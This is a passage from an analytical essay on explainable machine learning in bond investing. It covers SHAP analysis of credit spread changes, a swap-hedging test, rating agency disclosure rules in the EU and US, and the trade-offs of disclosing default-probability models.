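The best evidence on how people receive explanations comes from outside bond investing. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, at firms including banks, technology vendors and consultancies. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would use a system. One participant showed SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow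 the plots, so the participant sorted the inputs by hand into those with linear, inverse and complex effects. Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words. Portfolio managers might also prefer a sentence to a chart, but nobody seems to have asked a large group of bond investors what they want from an explanation of a default probability.

### Why credit spreads moved

A credit spread is the extra yield a bond pays over a safe one. In *Analyzing credit spread changes using explainable artificial intelligence*, Heger, Min and Zagst (2024) used SHAP to explain monthly changes in the spreads of 20 bond indices from 2002 to 2021. The indices cover American and euro-area bonds in five maturity bands. Half track corporate bonds and half track covered bonds, which banks back with a pool of assets such as mortgages.

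The models used eight inputs: the change in the ten-year Treasury rate and its square, the slope of the yield curve, stock returns, two measures of expected stock-market risk (the VIX and SKEW indices), the cost of trading bonds, and an OECD index of where the economy is heading. In earlier research, linear regressions on such inputs explained only about a quarter of the movement in spreads.

On the data used to fit it, a random forest explained 77% of the variation and a linear regression 18%. To find out why, Heger and colleagues measured how much of the forest's output came from interactions, using a statistic that can be written as

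H² = Σ (f − f₁ − f₂)² / Σ f²

f is the model's output, f₁ the average effect of one input, and f₂ the average effect of the others together, each measured from its mean. Suppose a fall in stocks alone adds 0.1 points to the spread and the other inputs alone add 0.2, but together they add 0.45. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction, and the ratio for that month is (0.15/0.45)², or 11%. The highest scores in the study were only around 0.3. The forest's curves for single inputs were clearly bent, so Heger and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to nonlinear effects.

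This is good news for readable models, because an additive model can also fit a curve to each input. Heger and colleagues did not try one. They did include local polynomial regression, an older method that fits a simple formula around each point, and on new data it did as well as the forest:

| Model | Variation explained in the fitted data | Typical error on new data | Correct direction on new data |
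|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18% | 0.199 | 52.8% |
| Local polynomial regression | 14% | 0.132 | 54.0% |
| Random forest | 77% | 0.133 | 56.6% |

The 77% therefore mostly measures how closely the forest can follow data it has already seen, and some of the bends in its curves may be chance patterns. The differences in direction between the models were not statistically significant. None of the models was a plain forecast of no change, so the regression may have been easy to beat. The American covered-bond series began only in 2013 and three of them ended early, so the researchers filled in the missing years with estimates from other bond yields.

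SHAP explains each month separately. In January 2002, the eight contributions for American corporate bonds of five to seven years add up to a fall of 0.034 points, of which the OECD index accounts for 0.012. The large jumps of September 2008 and March 2020 came mainly from stock returns, Treasury rates and the OECD index. In the euro area, the VIX mattered more during crises. In the calm years of 2013 and 2014, the contributions were more even. An investor could use these explanations to account for a bad month to clients, but they would be little help in predicting one, because the OECD publishes its index only after the month it describes, and the forest predicted the direction of the spread correctly just 47% of the time for the American five-to-seven-year bonds.

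#### The hedging test

Heger and colleagues also used the model's curves to design a hedge with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults and gain value when investors become more worried about default. They fitted the same kind of model to swap spreads and drew a partial dependence curve for each input. They then chose the multiple α that brings the swap curve closest to the bond curve:

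minimise Σ (bond curve − α × swap curve)²

Suppose that at three levels of stock returns, the spread changes are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05 points on the bond curve and 0.20, 0.08 and −0.04 points on the swap curve. Multiplying the swap curve by the best α, about 1.46, gives 0.29, 0.12 and −0.06, close to the bond curve at all three levels.

For the inputs shown, the curves matched well for American corporate bonds of five to seven years, and Heger and colleagues conclude that hedging with them can work. But they matched curves from two models and did not calculate the profits and losses of a hedged portfolio, partly because they had indices instead of actual holdings. The method also gives a separate α for each input. If α is 1.46 units of the swap for stock returns and 0.6 for Treasury rates, the investor can buy only one amount, and the study does not show how to choose it.

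### Explaining a spread and explaining a default

A bond's spread covers more than expected losses. If an issuer has a 1% probability of default and bondholders would lose 60% in a default, expected losses account for 0.6 points of a 3-point spread. The rest compensates investors for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bond. A correct explanation of the spread can therefore give almost no information about whether the company will pay.

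The spread study also uses different inputs from a default model. All eight describe the whole market or economy, so its SHAP values cannot show why one issuer is riskier than another. A default model uses each company's own debts, profits and cash.

The explanation an investor needs depends on how long she can hold the bond. Suppose the spread on a bond with a duration of five years rises by 1 percentage point because traders want more compensation for bonds that are hard to sell. The price falls by about 5%, even if the PD has not changed. An insurer that holds the bond to maturity can ignore the fall, but a fund whose clients are withdrawing money may have to sell at the lower price. The fund therefore needs a model of spreads or returns, such as the readable one from Bell and colleagues, alongside its default model.

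### What rating agencies must disclose

A rating agency's analysts present a case to a committee, which votes on the letter grade. The agency may use models, but the grade is the committee's opinion. EU law and American securities law both require registered agencies to explain these opinions to the public:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Publish methodologies and descriptions of models | Publish a general description of procedures and methodologies, including models |
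| Assumptions | Publish the key ones, and show how the rating depends on them, with best and worst cases | Name up to five that would affect the rating most if they proved false, with examples |
| Reasons for a rating | Explain its key elements when announcing it | Publish a form with each rating that covers its main assumptions, data and limitations |
| Warning to the issuer | Give the main grounds at least one full working day before publication | No fixed period |
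| Change of method | Consult for a month on material changes, then review affected ratings within six months | Promptly publish material changes, the reasons and the likely effect on current ratings |

Regulators in both places are not allowed to dictate the content of ratings or the methods behind them, so an agency could lawfully base its ratings on a boosted ensemble. EU law would still require the agency to apply the method systematically and test it against past defaults.

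A SHAP chart would meet only some of these duties. It would help an agency give its reasons for a rating, provided the agency also explained why the committee departed from the model. It might be most useful in the day before publication, which issuers are given to correct factual errors. If the chart shows leverage of 80% next to a large contribution, an issuer whose leverage is 60% will see at once that the figure is wrong.

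The chart is much less useful for showing how a rating depends on assumptions. In the earlier example of two inputs that reinforce each other, the PD was 12%, and SHAP attributed 5.5 points to leverage. Given only the issuer's interest coverage, the model predicts an average PD of 4%, not the 6.5% a reader might infer by subtracting leverage's contribution, because removing leverage also removes the joint effect. To show how a rating depends on an assumption, the agency has to change the assumption and run the model again. Many assumptions are not model inputs. For example, an analyst may assume that a government will rescue a state-owned railway, which a chart of financial ratios would not show.

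Describing the method would mean publishing the type of model, the training data, the definition of default and the main weaknesses, which a chart does not cover. An agency's duties when it changes its method also make frequent retraining awkward. If an agency retrained its ensemble every month and the ratings changed materially each time, each update could require a month of consultation in the EU.

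### Default scores that are not ratings

The large agencies also belong to groups that sell default probabilities calculated by software, mostly through separate businesses. S&P Global Market Intelligence prints its model scores in lowercase letters, such as bbb, to distinguish them from ratings, and states that the ratings business takes no part in producing them.

EU law defines a credit score as a measure of creditworthiness from a pre-established statistical model, without substantial input from a rating analyst, and exempts scores on consumer, commercial and industrial obligations from the rules for credit ratings. Whether an automatic probability of default (PD) for a bond issuer qualifies for this exemption may depend on the product, but a vendor has a good argument that it does not have to publish the reasons for each PD.

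Vendors publish a fair amount voluntarily. Moody's has released papers on how its Expected Default Frequency uses past defaults to turn a distance to default into a PD. In 2017 its researchers also published a comparison of machine-learning methods with RiskCalc, its generalised additive model for private companies. The ensemble methods ranked companies about as well as RiskCalc, but the researchers found the ensembles' forecasts sometimes hard to explain and sometimes counterintuitive. Adding data on how borrowers had used and repaid their loans improved every method by more than 10 percentage points.

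These papers let an investor judge the general approach, and clients can usually see which inputs matter most for a given company. Outsiders still can't recalculate a PD, because they lack the exact formula and the database of defaults. They also have to rely largely on the vendor's own tests of accuracy. An investor can partly make up for this by saving each PD when she receives it and later comparing these PDs with actual defaults, though this takes years.

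### What disclosure could cost

#### Giving away the formula

Vendors object that competitors could copy a fully disclosed model. The worry is reasonable, since a competitor can work out a simple formula even from its forecasts. A logistic regression with eight inputs has nine unknown coefficients, including the intercept, and a competitor can normally calculate them from the inputs and exact PDs of nine issuers. A competitor could imitate an ensemble by training its own model on thousands of the vendor's PDs.

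An investor rarely needs a model's formula. The vendor could give her the reasons for its predictions about the issuers whose bonds she holds, the results of tests on years after the training data, and answers to what-if questions. An independent validator could inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The investor would have to trust the validator, which is easier if the vendor doesn't choose it. Banks already have to understand the models they buy, so vendors have had to find ways to share such information with some of their customers.

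#### Issuers that adjust their accounts

Companies that know how a model works can also tailor their accounts to it. In the Italian random forest, PDs rose sharply when cash fell below 25% of short-term debt. Suppose a company has €40 million of cash and €200 million of short-term debt, a ratio of 20%. If it delays paying €10 million to its suppliers until January, its year-end accounts will show €50 million of cash, and the resulting 25% ratio will lower its PD even though the company is no safer.

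Keeping a model secret gives limited protection against manipulation, because any finance director can guess that cash and leverage matter. Rating agencies have published their criteria for years, and they guard against manipulation by adjusting companies' accounts before using them. A modeller could take similar precautions by averaging cash over four quarters, adding unpaid supplier bills to short-term debt, or including the share price, which is harder to manipulate. An issuer may also respond to a known model by issuing shares and repaying debt. Bondholders should welcome this, because it makes the company safer. Vendors could reasonably publish the inputs and the direction of their effects while keeping exact thresholds private.

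#### Many investors selling on one signal

If many funds use the same model, they may all try to sell at once. Suppose ten funds each hold $20 million of a bond and sell when its predicted probability of default (PD) passes 5%. If $4 million of the bond changes hands on a normal day, their $200 million equals 50 days of trading, and the price will probably collapse. A model that uses market prices will then raise the PD again. The higher yield also makes refinancing more expensive for the issuer, so the forecast can help cause the default.

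However, the funds would sell together even if the model were secret, because they share the same model and cut-off. Explanations may help, because a manager who sees that most of a rise in PD comes from a falling price can conclude that she has learned little new about the company, and wait.

The danger also seems small for now. Most investors in the Barclays survey said AI plays only a minor role in their trading, and most firms in the AFM survey expected it to have little effect on contagion or liquidity over the next three years. The AFM finding is weak reassurance, because one firm can't see how many others would sell on the same day. EU law requires banks, insurers, fund managers and several other kinds of investor to make their own credit assessments and not to rely solely or mechanically on ratings. That duty was written for ratings, so it may not stop a fund from selling automatically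 when a vendor's PD passes 5%.
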